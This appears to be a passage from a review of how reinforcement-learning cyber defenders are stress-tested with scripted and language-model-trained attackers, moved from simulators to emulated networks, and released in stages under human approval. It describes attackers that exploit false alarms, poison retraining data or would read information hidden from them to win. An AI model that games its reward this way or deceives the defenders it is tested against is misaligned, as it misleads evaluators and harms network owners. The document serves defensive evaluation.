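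Once the defender is frozen, the tester needs to know how much its score varies by chance. The CAGE 4 evaluation script fixes the seed for the simulated network but not for the policy's choices, so the same defender gets a different score each time. Rice and colleagues attribute 88.9% of the variance in KEEP's episode scores to these choices and their consequences, and the rest to differences between the simulated networks. Runs of 100 episodes with the same policy differed by up to 14.9 points, while only 4.65 points separate the top two entries on the competition's leaderboard. The tester should therefore run the test without manipulation several times before attributing a small drop in score to the manipulation.

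### Scripted attackers the defender has not met

Scripted attackers take little compute to run and are easy for others to repeat, but a long list of them may not be a hard test. *Trident* (2026) collected 12 scripted attackers for CAGE 4, including the default one. Rice and colleagues ran KEEP against eight of the alternatives, and it scored better against seven than against the default script. The eighth, which avoids machines where its attacks keep failing, lowered the score only from −187.32 to −205.66.

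They then wrote a harsher script by hand, called Wrecker. It uses the same actions as the default script but gains root faster, spends more time disrupting services, and keeps returning to machines it already controls. KEEP's score fell to −1,115.65 and H-MARL Expert's to −842.76, about six times their usual losses. Wrecker does so much damage because it concentrates on actions that lower the defender's score, whereas most of the other scripts only change which part of the network they attack. A tester can write a script like this for any defender by starting from that defender's reward.

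### How Trident trains an attacker

*Trident* goes further and trains a language model to write attack programs for the two simulators. The process has four stages:

1. A set of rules and a frozen model with 14 billion parameters summarise the log of an earlier simulated attack. They keep every success and a sample of the failures.
2. A planner, a model with 7 billion parameters, reads the summary and proposes a strategy.
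3. A frozen coding model turns the strategy into a Python program, with up to three attempts to repair errors.
4. The program attacks the frozen defender for a whole episode, and the result becomes the planner's reward.

Only the planner learns, training with GRPO on groups of eight strategies written from the same summary. It earns points for finding machines, gaining control of them and disrupting services, and loses points for failed actions. It also gets a large penalty if the program tries to read information that the simulator hides from attackers, such as which hosts are decoys. Any test with a trained attacker needs a rule like this, because the attacker could otherwise win easily by reading hidden information.

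In CyberWheel, the reward also needed a penalty for touching decoys. The simulator's standard scoring rewards the attacker for disrupting a decoy and the defender for attracting the attack, so both scores can rise together. Under that scoring, the planner learned to attack decoys repeatedly. Once penalised, it learned to abandon a suspicious host after repeated failures.

The language model doesn't choose actions during an episode, and its program can react to events only in ways already written into the code. In CAGE 4, the program changes how the default attacker prioritises targets, chooses actions and handles new information. In CyberWheel, the program only selects targets. Each defender faced a planner trained specifically against it. The scores below are averages over three runs, with 500 episodes per run in CAGE 4 and 188 in CyberWheel. Lower scores mean the attacker did more damage.

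| Defender | Default script | Untrained planner | PPO attacker | *Trident* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph-based defender, CAGE 4 | −202.34 | −498.74 | −311.11 | −2,083.68 |
| H-MARL Expert, CAGE 4 | −132.63 | −598.09 | −271.88 | −849.85 |
| HMARL4, a second hierarchical defender, CAGE 4 | −940.87 | −1,701.01 | −314.52 | −2,241.72 |
| MARL, five separately trained agents, CAGE 4 | −171.09 | −435.84 | −262.13 | −1,716.73 |
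| PPO defender with decoys, CyberWheel | 4,574.59 | 2,107.84 | −66.35 | 35.70 |

The planner raised the four CAGE 4 defenders' losses by an average of 183% before training and 628% after. But a trained attacker isn't always necessary to find a weakness this large. Wrecker, which was written by hand, did about as much damage to H-MARL Expert as the trained planner did, although Wrecker's designers had the advantage of knowing which parts of the default script *Trident* changes.

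These results show that the defenders cope badly with unfamiliar attack plans, but they do not test deception, because the planner received no reward for misleading the defender and the simulators gave it no action for falsifying a reading. To measure deception separately, engineers could train two attackers with the same budget and give only one deceptive actions. The difference in the damage they cause would show how much deception adds to it.

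### What happens when engineers retrain the defender

All the defenders in *Trident* stayed frozen throughout, so the 628% figure doesn't measure how much of the damage they could have prevented by training against the new attacks. The paper's appendix describes retraining the graph-based defender for 500,000 episodes, but only to recreate KEEP from its published code.

Rice and colleagues report a small experiment that comes closer. They continued training KEEP against Wrecker, using three training seeds. KEEP's average score against Wrecker improved by 72, 109 and 26 points for the three seeds. The average gain across seeds, 69 points, is only about 6% of KEEP's original loss of 1,116.

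They also continued training the defender against a milder version of Wrecker, which returned less often to machines it controlled. One of the three defenders improved by 70 points, while the other two got worse by 52 and 124. The experiment shows that more training against an attacker can leave a defender weaker against that attacker. It is too small to show that training against harsh attackers fails in general, and KEEP's training software has several faults.

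### Percentages and points can disagree

The 628% figure is an average of four percentages. The graph-based defender's loss grew from 202.34 to 2,083.68, an increase of 1,881 points, or 930%. MARL's grew by 1,546 points, or 903%. For the two hierarchical defenders, the measures point in opposite directions:

| Defender | Original loss | Loss under attack | Increase in points | Increase in percent |
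|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-MARL Expert | 132.63 | 849.85 | 717 | 541% |
| HMARL4 | 940.87 | 2,241.72 | 1,301 | 138% |

H-MARL Expert lost fewer points than HMARL4 and finished with a much better score. HMARL4 looks more robust in percentage terms because its score was already poor. A company choosing between them would care more about the final scores, since those reflect how much damage an attacker can do.

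Averaging percentages also gives defenders with small original losses more influence. If we add up the losses of all four defenders instead, the total grows from 1,447 to 6,892, an increase of 376%.

The percentages also depend on where zero falls on the scoring scale. If the designers of CAGE 4 had added 1,000 points to every episode's score, H-MARL Expert would fall from 867 to 150, a drop of 83%, while HMARL4 would fall from 59 to −1,242, a drop of 2,200%. The attacks and the points lost would be the same, but HMARL4 would look far less robust. For the same reason, the CyberWheel defender's 99% loss isn't milder than HMARL4's 138%. CyberWheel scores start well above zero, so a 99% loss removes nearly everything the defender had earned.

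Points also have a weakness, because they combine different kinds of penalty. At the default setting, 77 of the 187 points that KEEP loses are penalties for using Restore. KEEP uses Restore about as often against Wrecker, so these penalties make up a much smaller share of its loss there. Its loss grows by 496% with them included and by about 850% without them. A report should therefore give both original scores, the change in points and a breakdown of the penalties, and can optionally include the percentage.

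A defender that does nothing is another useful baseline. Rice and colleagues put its score in CAGE 4 at −6,592.68. Running this baseline against each new attacker would show whether a defender that scores badly against that attacker still prevents most of the harm or is hardly better than no defence.

### Why one trained attacker is not enough

*Trident* also trained an ordinary PPO attacker against each defender. This attacker chose individual actions from numerical observations and trained for about 4 million simulator steps, compared with 1.2 million for each CAGE 4 planner. In CAGE 4, it did much less damage than the planner. Against HMARL4 it did less damage than even the default script, so a tester who relied on it would have judged HMARL4 three times as good as it was.

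In CyberWheel, however, the PPO attacker did slightly more damage than the planner, pushing the defender's score below zero. The gap of 102 points is small next to the 4,575 points the defender originally earned, and three runs are too few to measure it precisely. Even so, no attacker in the study was the most damaging against every defender. The worst result found so far is only a lower limit on the damage an attacker could do.

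Shaikh, Bastian and Shah (2026), in *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration*, instead combined a frozen language model with a PPO controller. The language model set a goal every 20 steps, or sooner if an action failed. The controller chose an action at each step and received a bonus for following the plan. The experiments used H-MARL Expert in CAGE 4 rather than a commercial security orchestration product, the kind that automates a company's response to alerts. Each training run could last up to 48 hours.

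The best combination of a language model and the PPO controller compromised at least one machine in each of the 200 test episodes. Of 14 language models working without the PPO controller, only six ever compromised a machine, and the best succeeded in 30% of episodes. A PPO attacker without a language model never succeeded, because it learned to repeat a single scanning action.

Shaikh and colleagues conclude that neither method is sufficient on its own. Their evidence about PPO is weak because they designed the reward for the combined attacker and did not adjust it for PPO alone. The PPO attacker in *Trident* doubled H-MARL Expert's loss, so PPO can work against this defender. An attacker may fail because it trained badly, so engineers should check that it can beat a passive defender, as Meijer did, before counting its failure as a success for the defender being tested.

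The measure of success was also too easy to meet. One version of the combined attacker compromised a machine in 199 of 200 episodes while averaging fewer than three attack actions per episode. The best version averaged about 18. Both look nearly perfect on this measure, although they probably did very different amounts of damage. The default script might do just as well, but Shaikh and colleagues did not include it. Rice and colleagues report that it controls an average of 18.9% of the machines KEEP protects at any given step. Without the defender's score or the rate of disrupted services, we can't tell whether the new attacker is more dangerous.

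### Setting the attacker's budget

The attacker's budget should state how many episodes it can practise for, what it can observe and which actions it can use. In CAGE 4, 1.2 million steps amount to 2,400 episodes against the real defender. An intruder could hardly stage that many intrusions in a company unnoticed, but could practise on a stolen copy of the defender or on a surrogate. Testers should try attackers that practise directly against the defender and attackers that practise on a surrogate, since an attack that works only after direct practice is a less immediate threat than one that transfers from a surrogate.

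The report should also show how the damage changes as the attacker trains. If the damage is still growing when training ends, training the attacker slightly longer would increase it further, and the final score underestimates the risk. McFadden and colleagues found that 47 of the 66 papers they reviewed did not fully show that training had settled on a stable policy. In their own experiment with MiniCAGE, two of four PPO configurations were still improving after 2.5 million steps.

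### The worst case and the cost to users

The worst case includes both the defender's average score against the most damaging attacker and how badly it does in its worst episodes against each attacker. McFadden and colleagues recommend measures such as conditional value at risk, which Bates and colleagues used to average the worst 5% of cases.

Choosing the worst of many results tends to overstate the damage, because some attackers will look especially damaging by luck. The tester can correct this by rerunning the most damaging attacker with new seeds and reporting the second result.

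The number of episodes should depend on the smallest effect that matters. The specification for the 100-host company counted an attack as successful if it raised the payroll server's compromise rate by at least 5 percentage points. If that rate is normally about 10%, comparing 100 episodes with manipulation to 100 without gives a standard error of about 4 points, which is too large to detect a 5-point difference reliably. With 500 of each, the standard error falls to about 2 points.

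Testers need to measure disruption to users separately, because a CAGE 4 score combines it with other penalties. The simulator's function for separating them fails with an error, and the evaluation script doesn't record rewards at each step, so testers have to add that recording themselves.

They should also count how often the defender interrupts healthy machines. KEEP completes about 77 Restores per episode. Rice and colleagues found an intruder on the machine just before 45.6% of them, so about 42 Restores per episode are unnecessary.

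If a Restore instead counts as correct whenever the machine has an unresolved alert, KEEP's accuracy rises to 71.6%. This measure is a poor choice for testing deception because an attacker could trigger false alerts on healthy machines, and every resulting Restore would count as correct. The simulator tracks which machines are really compromised, so testers should use that information.

### Repeating the training

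Running one trained defender many times shows how much its results vary, but not whether the training method works reliably. Rice and colleagues retrained KEEP from scratch with three seeds, after repairing some faults in the training software. The final scores against the default script were −316.72, −218.71 and −189.97. Only the last matched the published defender. A company that retrains its defender every few months should test each new version, because the same method may not produce the same protection.

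Attackers vary just as much. In one variation of the *Trident* experiment, the coding model had no chance to repair its errors. Three planners trained this way against H-MARL Expert reduced its score to −646, −741 and −1,358. The researchers preferred the version with repairs because its results were more consistent, at about −850 each time. Consistency is useful for comparing training methods. But someone looking for the worst case should keep the attacker that reached −1,358, because averaging its result with the others hides the most serious weakness the study found in this defender.

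McFadden and colleagues recommend at least five training runs, and 20 or 50 for stronger claims. Of the papers they reviewed, 38 did not analyse multiple runs and another six did so only partially. Repeating both the defender's and the attackers' training is expensive, because training five attackers against each of five defenders requires 25 attacker training runs. A company that intends to deploy one particular defender can save money by testing only that version against many attackers. Researchers who claim that a training method makes defenders robust need to repeat the defender's training as well.

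### Published claims that now look weaker

The ranking of CAGE 4 defenders is less informative than it appears. H-MARL Expert scores 50.89 points better than KEEP against the default script, but 40.3 of those points come from using Restore less often. Rice and colleagues examined five sets of published results that compare defenders or attackers in CAGE 4. None gave enough detail about the defender's version, the random seeds, the scoring and the attacker for its numbers to be compared with the others.

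*Trident*, one of the five, says that the graph-based defender followed the official training recipe, but the copy in the paper's public code has a larger network and different PPO settings. It isn't clear whether this copy produced the published scores. The percentages for that defender therefore describe a retrained version of KEEP and may not apply exactly to the original.

Another of the five, a 2026 study of a hierarchical defender called HC-MARL, reports a score of −146.2 for its three-level version and −388.5 for the same design without a filter that limits which actions the agents can choose. The filter could explain the defender's advantage over its competitors, and the study doesn't report how much the hierarchy adds. McFadden and colleagues found this kind of uncertainty in half of the papers they reviewed, where the improvement might have come from how the engineers set up the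 task rather than from what the agent learned. Their review excludes multi-agent systems, so the proportion may differ for CAGE 4.

Castro and colleagues' comparison of language models with KEEP also needs re-examining. In one episode, they grouped 101 of the language model's 499 actions under a pattern in which it ordered an analysis while still placing a decoy. The simulator discards such orders, so part of the language model's poor result may be due to how the team connected it to CAGE 4.

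Zhong and colleagues reported good results for learned decoy placement, but only against two scripted attackers, neither of which could learn to avoid decoys. In CyberWheel, a defender that relied on decoys lost almost all its reward against two different trained attackers. The simulators differ, so this doesn't show that the agent by Zhong and colleagues would fail in the same way, but it does make that agent's scores weak evidence of robustness.

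The same caution applies to defenders trained on a mixture of scripts, including Farooq and Kunz's general defender and the "robust" one by Galinkin and colleagues. PSRO, which keeps adding trained attackers to the pool, should prepare a defender better, but the finished defender still needs testing against attackers from outside the pool. Han and colleagues' method for reversing false readings also needs such a test, because their attacker chose which readings to falsify without trying to exploit the correction.

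## Moving the defender to a real network

The attackers in *Trident* and the CAGE 4 audit exposed serious weaknesses in the defenders, but those tests ran only in simulators. On a company's network, commands can fail, security tools flag harmless programs, and employees may undo the defender's work. Sim-to-real transfer is how well a policy keeps its performance under these conditions. Before a defender reaches a live network, researchers can test it in emulation, which runs real software on virtual machines or containers. They can also use a cyber range, a larger emulated network for security exercises.

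| | Simulator | Emulation | Cyber range | Live network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue actions | follow the designers' rules | can be slow or fail | can also disrupt other systems | can also interrupt real work |
| Readings | come from the true state, sometimes with added errors | come from real security tools | come from real tools amid background activity | come from real tools, with no record of the truth |
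| Users | absent or simulated | scripts | scripts with work schedules | people |
| Attackers | choose abstract actions | run real attack tools | run real tools, automatically or by hand | unknown people and programs |

### Where simulators and networks differ

The time an action takes can vary between machines. On the eight-machine testbed in *FOE-Dreamer*, isolating a machine took less than a second, while a reboot took two to six seconds, depending on how busy the machine was. The defender received new readings every five seconds, so some could arrive before a reboot finished.

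Commands can also fail without the defender finding out. In the cyber-range experiments by Nyberg and colleagues, some commands never ran because the security software's queue was full, but the defender updated its record of the network as if every command had worked. Checking is difficult because a machine that the defender has switched off can't report back.

The first version of the command that blocked a machine's traffic also stopped its alerts from reaching the log server, so the defender could no longer see what was happening on that machine. Some alerts were unrelated to any attack because Windows programs such as Microsoft Defender generated events even when no users or attackers were active.

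The simulated users could originally turn machines on, as an employee might, and they restarted computers that the defender had shut down. Nyberg and colleagues removed this ability. A real company would instead have to warn its staff or use a form of isolation that survives a restart.

Network layouts also change. Many defenders take a fixed-length list of readings as input, so adding a laptop can mean retraining the policy. Nyberg and colleagues instead store facts about machines, accounts and connections in a database and turn them into a graph. Their neural network applies the same calculations to every machine and distinguishes machines by their type and connections, not their names. Randomly removing machines from a set of three minor ones did not significantly change the results, although this is a small change for a network of 37 machines.

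For several rounds, a fault left the range's automated attacker almost harmless, and the researchers credited the defenders for the good scores. They discovered the mistake when a defender that did nothing also scored well. After that, they began each day by running the attacker with no defender to check that the attacker still worked.

### Why training usually starts in a simulator

Emulation is more realistic than simulation but far too slow for most training. One FARLAND training run used about 120,000 episodes. At ten minutes per episode, running them one after another in emulation would take about 833 days, or 104 days with eight copies of the network running in parallel. Molina-Markham and colleagues therefore designed FARLAND to train defenders in simulation and to use emulation to estimate the simulator's probabilities and check the finished policies.

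Nyberg and Johnson (*Learning automated defense strategies using graph-based cyber attack simulations*, 2023) trained and evaluated each policy in about 20 minutes in a small simulator. Nyberg and colleagues later trained defenders on 2 million simulated steps, which would take 694 days on the cyber range, where each step lasts 30 seconds.

Testing needs far fewer episodes than training. Nyberg and colleagues ran 134 two-hour episodes on the range. With half an hour before each one for the network to settle, this adds up to about two weeks. A company that can't train in emulation may still be able to test there.

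### Moving attack agents between simulators

A policy can fail in a new environment simply because the numbers it receives mean something different there. Saika, Du and Piplai (2026) tried to solve this problem in *Crossing the Cyber Divide* without retraining the policy. Their agents were attackers, so the results don't directly show how well defenders transfer.

They trained PPO attackers in CyberWheel and moved them to two other simulators, NetSecGame and CyberBattleSim. The method has three parts:

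1. A hand-written translator converts each simulator's observations into a common format. For each machine, it records how far the attack has progressed, whether the attacker can reach it and whether it is the target.
2. The policy chooses a machine, and a second translator picks the next suitable action in the new simulator. For a machine that is ready to be attacked, this means exploiting a service in NetSecGame or connecting to the machine in CyberBattleSim.
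3. A neural network called an encoder adjusts the observations until another network can no longer easily tell which simulator they came from. This is a form of adversarial training, but it involves no intruder and doesn't prepare the policy for deception.

The table shows how often the attackers won. The CyberWheel figures are for the policies that moved to NetSecGame.

| Attacker | CyberWheel, before transfer | NetSecGame, after transfer | CyberBattleSim, after transfer |
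|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | not reported | 0.2% | 0% |
| No translation | 21.7% | 13.5% | not reported |
| Translation only | 99.1% | 47.4% | 0% |
| Translation and encoder | 60.5% | 45.2% | 100% |

Saika and colleagues emphasise that the encoder reduced the gap between CyberWheel and NetSecGame from 51.7 points to 15.3. But it did so by lowering the score in CyberWheel, and it also slightly lowered the attacker's win rate in NetSecGame. For anyone choosing a policy to deploy, the score in the new environment matters more than the size of the gap.

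The CyberBattleSim result looks much better, but it comes from only 20 episodes of one task. The version without the encoder also seems to have done little more than reshape the raw observations to the right length, so the jump from 0% to 100% may be due as much to better translation of the observations as to the encoder.

The real-world part of the study is even weaker. NASim, a fourth simulator, can also run its scenarios on containers and virtual machines with real exploits. Saika and colleagues compared how often the transferred attackers and an attacker on the emulated network used each of five types of action. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The transferred attackers scored 0.085 and 0.087, and an untransferred attacker that never won scored 0.111.

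An attack with similar proportions of actions can still fail if the attacker uses them in the wrong order or on the wrong machines. Saika and colleagues leave full emulation results to future work and expect problems with exploit versions, delayed feedback and unpredictable services. For now, the translation method could be most useful to testers who want to try an attacker from one simulator against a defender in another.

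### From a simulator to 37 virtual machines

Nyberg and colleagues moved defenders from a simulator to a network of 37 virtual machines on Crate, a cyber range that the Swedish Defence Research Agency runs. The network had a payroll server, a mail server, databases and employee computers. An automated tool called Lore attacked it for two hours at a time, using one of two strategies. The "guided" attacker ignored machines off the fastest route to the payroll server, while the "exploratory" attacker chose its targets more randomly and had more actions.

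The defender could switch off a machine or block its traffic to other parts of the network. It had no command to reverse either action. At each step, the cost was:

cost = (confidentiality + integrity ratings of compromised machines) + (availability ratings of machines switched off) + ½ × (availability ratings of machines blocked)

An employee computer has ratings of 2 for confidentiality, 5 for integrity and 5 for availability. The defender therefore loses 7 points per step if an intruder controls the computer, 5 if the defender switches it off and 2.5 if the defender blocks it. A two-hour episode has 240 steps, so a defender that switches off a healthy computer at the start loses 1,200 points.

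The researchers tested five people with experience of analysing logs and the four kinds of defender from *The MAL Simulator*, including the simple rule that acts on every alert. The table gives their average scores with simulated users active. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Defender | Guided attacker | Exploratory attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | −2,883 | −10,875 |
| Simple rule | −9,525 | −12,157 |
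| Trained on accurate readings | −13,205 | −14,270 |
| Trained on 1% errors | −5,812 | −8,597 |
| Human operators | −2,956 | −2,875 |

The defender trained on readings that contained errors beat the simple rule against both attackers, while the one trained on accurate readings did worse than the rule. In the earlier simulations by Nyberg and Johnson, learned defenders had outperformed simple rules.

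Against the guided attacker, however, doing nothing beat every automated defender. An unanswered attack lost the defender 2,883 points, less than the 3,600-point penalty for switching off three healthy employee computers at the start. The human operators did no better than doing nothing against this attacker. Against the exploratory attacker, they did far better than any automated defender, suffering less damage from the attack than the best learned defender and causing about a fifth as much disruption.

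The ranking depends on how much a company values uninterrupted work. With users active, the best learned defender would do better than doing nothing only if the cost of the guided attack were more than about 3.4 times as high. Nyberg and colleagues put the necessary increase at roughly 30%, which is close to the figure for episodes without users. Against the exploratory attacker, the learned defender would still be worthwhile if attacks cost about 30% less.

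The evaluation includes no simulator score for the same network and attackers, so we can't calculate how much performance the defenders lost when they moved to the real network. In the team's simulator tests on another network, doing nothing was by far the worst option, even when the readings contained errors. A company relying on those scores could have chosen a defender that did more harm than the guided attacker.

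Some of the loss probably came from unplanned differences between the simulator and the range. A defender could shut the attacker out completely in the simulator, but not on the range, because the machine where the attack began had mistakenly been left without monitoring software. No defender could see or remove the intruder there. Because of another error, the defender's readings never showed the attacker connecting to other parts of the network. Each combination of automated defender, attacker and user activity also had only seven or eight episodes on average, and the results of the better of the learned defenders varied widely against the exploratory attacker.

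Neither learned defender trained against deception or corrupted rewards, and Lore did not deliberately manipulate them. But when the exploratory attacker scanned employee computers, it set off alerts even on machines it couldn't take over. An intruder who did this on purpose might be able to make the defender shut down much of the network.

### Training directly on running machines

*FOE-Dreamer* trains the defender on emulated machines from the start, rather than moving it from a simulator, so the study has no scores from before and after a transfer. The paper defines the "operational networks" in its title as emulated networks with real software, not production networks with real users and attackers.

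The testbed had two public web servers, an internal web server, a time server, a database server and three workstations. The defender could isolate or reboot a machine, increase its logging, place a decoy or wait. One scripted attacker, called Avoidant, left any machine that showed signs of being a decoy. The other, called Enticed, accepted more risk when a target looked valuable. Scripted users browsed websites, transferred files and administered servers.

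Training lasted three days on eight copies of the network. Each episode took 500 seconds, so the defender could complete at most about 4,100 episodes, far fewer than FARLAND's 120,000. To compensate, it learned a world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen next, and practised mostly inside that model. The model has separate parts for the effects of the defender's actions and for users' activity, and a third part that summarises the attacker's recent behaviour.

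The table gives average scores after three days. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Defender | Avoidant | Enticed |
|---|---|---|
| FOE-Dreamer | −48 | −38 |
| Without the separate model of users | −62 | −48 |
| Without the models of users and the attacker | −78 | −58 |
| Rainbow, an improved DQN | −102 | −76 |
| IQN, another DQN variant | −118 | −84 |
| Script that uses decoys | −138 | −88 |
| Random actions | −152 | −242 |
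| Does nothing | −178 | −285 |

FOE-Dreamer's losses were roughly half of Rainbow's. Even the simplest version of the world model beat Rainbow by 24 points against Avoidant. Adding the attacker model gained another 16 points, and modelling users separately gained 14.

The comparison isn't quite equal, because FOE-Dreamer received information during training that Rainbow and IQN never had. The testbed supplied the attacker's next action and target machine so that FOE-Dreamer could learn to predict them. FOE-Dreamer didn't need this information after training, but a company training a defender on its live network would have it only during exercises with its own attackers.

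The reward raises the same difficulty, since it penalises compromises and thefts that a company may not discover for weeks. Training on a live network would also mean staging thousands of intrusions while a defender that was still learning isolated and rebooted employees' computers. Training on copies of the network avoids this disruption, but somebody still has to check that they behave like the original.

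Both test attackers also appeared in training. The threat model excludes attackers that adapt to the defender, poison its training or mislead its world model. In one reported failure, the defender sometimes isolated and rebooted machines repeatedly while it was unsure which attacker it faced, interrupting users. An adaptive attacker might prolong that uncertainty by switching between cautious and bold behaviour.

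### Does competitive training transfer?

*Automated Cyber Defense Based on Reinforcement Learning Techniques* (Nguyen, 2025), a master's thesis from the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, comes closest of these studies to testing resistance to deception after the defender leaves the simulator. Nguyen trained attackers and defenders together in an extended version of NASim, then ran them on five virtual machines. Nguyen claims that performance stayed within 5% after the move.

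The thesis uses "realistic" to refer to both real software and added noise. The virtual machines ran Snort, a widely used intrusion detector, along with real attack tools, firewall rules and decoy services. Three of the five machines ran Windows in the simulator, but all five ran Linux in the emulated network.

The noise came from a deliberately strict detection rule, which raised an alert after three remote-login attempts within ten seconds. An employee mistyping a password or an intruder guessing passwords could trigger it. Each defender could block an address, place a decoy or wait. One defender trained with IPPO, in which each agent learns from its own information, and the other with MAPPO, which uses information from both agents during training.

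The table gives the average number of machines compromised in the noisy setting.

| Defender | Random attacker, simulator | Random attacker, virtual machines | Worst trained attacker, both settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.80 | 3.81 | 3 |
| MAPPO | 0.72 | 0.94 | 3 |
| IPPO | 0.68 | 0.90 | 2 |

Against the random attacker, the number of compromised machines rose by about 31% for MAPPO and 32% for IPPO after the move to virtual machines, far more than the 5% given in the thesis's abstract. The share of attacks that hit decoys fell from 36.7% to 31.9% for MAPPO and from 37.0% to 26.7% for IPPO. The results were identical in both settings only when the detector made no errors. Both defenders still prevented most of the random attacker's compromises on the virtual machines.

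The results against trained attackers are a more serious problem for the claim of robustness. In the noisy setting, MAPPO saved no machines from them and IPPO saved one. In the noise-free setting, the attackers compromised one machine with or without a defender, so the defender showed no benefit, although Nguyen describes limiting them to one machine as a sign of robust defence. A random attacker took over 3.8 machines when there was no defender, so the trained attackers may also have been poor at spreading through the network.

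Training included a simple form of deception. As the defenders improved, the attackers increasingly targeted the remote-login service, where frequent false alarms made real attacks harder to recognise. They then attacked the defenders on the virtual machines, where the same rule was producing false alarms. However, Nguyen set up the false alarms, and the attackers had no action for creating more or corrupting rewards. The thesis also doesn't compare these defenders with any trained without such attackers, so we can't tell whether the training made them harder to deceive.

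| Study | Where the agent ended up | Trained against deception or reward manipulation? | Manipulated there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saika and colleagues | two other simulators, plus a comparison with an emulated network | no, the agents were attackers | no |
| Nyberg and colleagues | 37 virtual machines | no, one defender trained on random errors | no, but ordinary activity caused false alerts |
| *FOE-Dreamer* | the eight virtual machines where it trained | no, the attackers only tried to avoid decoys | no |
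| Nguyen | five virtual machines | partly, attackers learned to exploit existing false alarms | partly, in the same way |

None of the four has a clear yes on both questions. FARLAND's defender trained against a deceptive attacker but never learned to stop that attacker, so it had no robustness that could transfer to a real network.

A direct test would be to train one defender with manipulation and another without it, then run both on the same emulated network with and without manipulation. Eight copies of a testbed like the one in *FOE-Dreamer* could run 500 episodes of each of the four combinations in less than two days. If manipulation reduced the performance of the defender trained with it less than that of the other, its robustness would have carried over to the emulated network.

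### Agents and attackers on live networks in late 2026

Organisations are deploying defensive agents without waiting for such a test. In October 2026, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads US Army Cyber Command, described a growing "agent workforce" on the Army's networks, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk (2026). The effort began in April with agents for a few jobs, such as data engineer, and grew to cover every role on a cyber protection team.

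Eubank said people still check all of the agents' work. The command monitors the agents, retrains them when necessary and gradually decides which tasks they can do alone. If retraining uses data from the live network, an intruder could also use it to poison the agents.

The Army also wants agents that respond to attacks. Through Project Griffin, it plans to develop a central system that detects malicious activity and acts within limits that people set. More than 100 companies submitted proposals, and the Army expected to announce two awards on 16 October. MeriTalk does not report how the Army trains its agents or whether it tests them against attackers who try to mislead them. The project is not yet evidence that such a system works.

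Attackers also use agentic offensive frameworks, which are software packages that carry out intrusions with AI agents. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said that, as of November 2026, it had responded to "numerous incidents" involving these frameworks, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026). The victims included federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure.

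An intrusion with these tools can go from the first foothold to data theft in minutes. Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, points out that an alert may arrive in seconds, but the decision to take a production system offline can take an hour. This delay is the best practical argument for letting a defender act without waiting for approval.

For now, the tools favour speed over stealth, and Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre expects them to run into decoys. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, warns in a draft briefing that decoys will have to change as the tools do. Help Net Security mentions no attempt by these attackers to mislead a defending agent. Defenders may therefore face fast, noisy attacks first, but an attacker who expects the defender to learn could use the same tools to generate large numbers of false alarms.

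### Releasing a defender in stages

A company can limit the harm from an unproven defender by giving it more freedom only as evidence accumulates, much as the Army describes. The plan below illustrates this for the 100-host company whose payroll server needs protection.

| Stage | What the defender may do alone | Evidence needed before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory mode | recommend actions to an analyst | few recommendations against healthy machines, including during staged manipulation |
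| Limited action | block one employee computer at a time for 15 minutes | commands take effect, blocks end on time and essential services keep running |
| Wider action | block up to five employee computers and place decoys | regular tests on a copy of the network, with attackers that adapt to the defender |

At every stage, reinstalling a machine or isolating the payroll server would still need a person's approval.

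In advisory mode, the defender receives live readings but can't change anything. Analysts record whether they agree with each recommendation, ideally after making their own decision before seeing it. If they check 300 recommended blocks and find no mistakes, the true error rate is probably below 1%, at 95% confidence. That estimate covers only ordinary conditions, and an intruder can deliberately create situations that rarely arise by chance. The company's own testers should therefore trigger alerts on healthy machines and falsify reports from machines they control.

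In advisory mode, the company also can't see how the attacker would have responded to a recommendation that an analyst rejected. It can test the recommendation in the same situation on an emulated copy of the network and compare the result with what happens when the defender does nothing.

The first actions the defender takes on its own should be easy to reverse. In the scoring scheme that Nyberg and colleagues used, the penalty for mistakenly blocking an employee computer is 75 points for 15 minutes and 600 for two hours. The penalty for mistakenly switching it off for two hours is 1,200. Blocking a computer should leave its connection to the log server open, and a separate check should confirm that the block worked.

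An intruder could wait for a time-limited block to expire. Before it does, an analyst or a second sensor should check the machine, and the block should continue if there is still evidence of an intrusion. Some actions are harder to undo than they seem. Nyberg and colleagues withdrew a command that removed user accounts because Lore usually took over the administrator account, and removing that account broke the machine.

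Rollback means undoing the defender's changes and, if necessary, returning to an earlier version of its policy. The company needs a record of every change, a saved copy of the firewall rules and the last policy that passed its tests. Restoring all eight virtual machines in *FOE-Dreamer* took 35 to 90 seconds. On a live payroll server, restoring an old copy could erase records of recent payments, so the company would need a separate backup of the data.

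The rollback can start automatically when the defender exceeds a set limit, such as trying to block more than five computers within ten minutes. But an intruder who knows about the limit could set off false alarms until the defender shuts down. When the limit is exceeded, the system should therefore alert an analyst and switch to a simple set of tested rules, while keeping any blocks that independent evidence supports. After retraining, the new policy should start in advisory mode while the old one remains in control.
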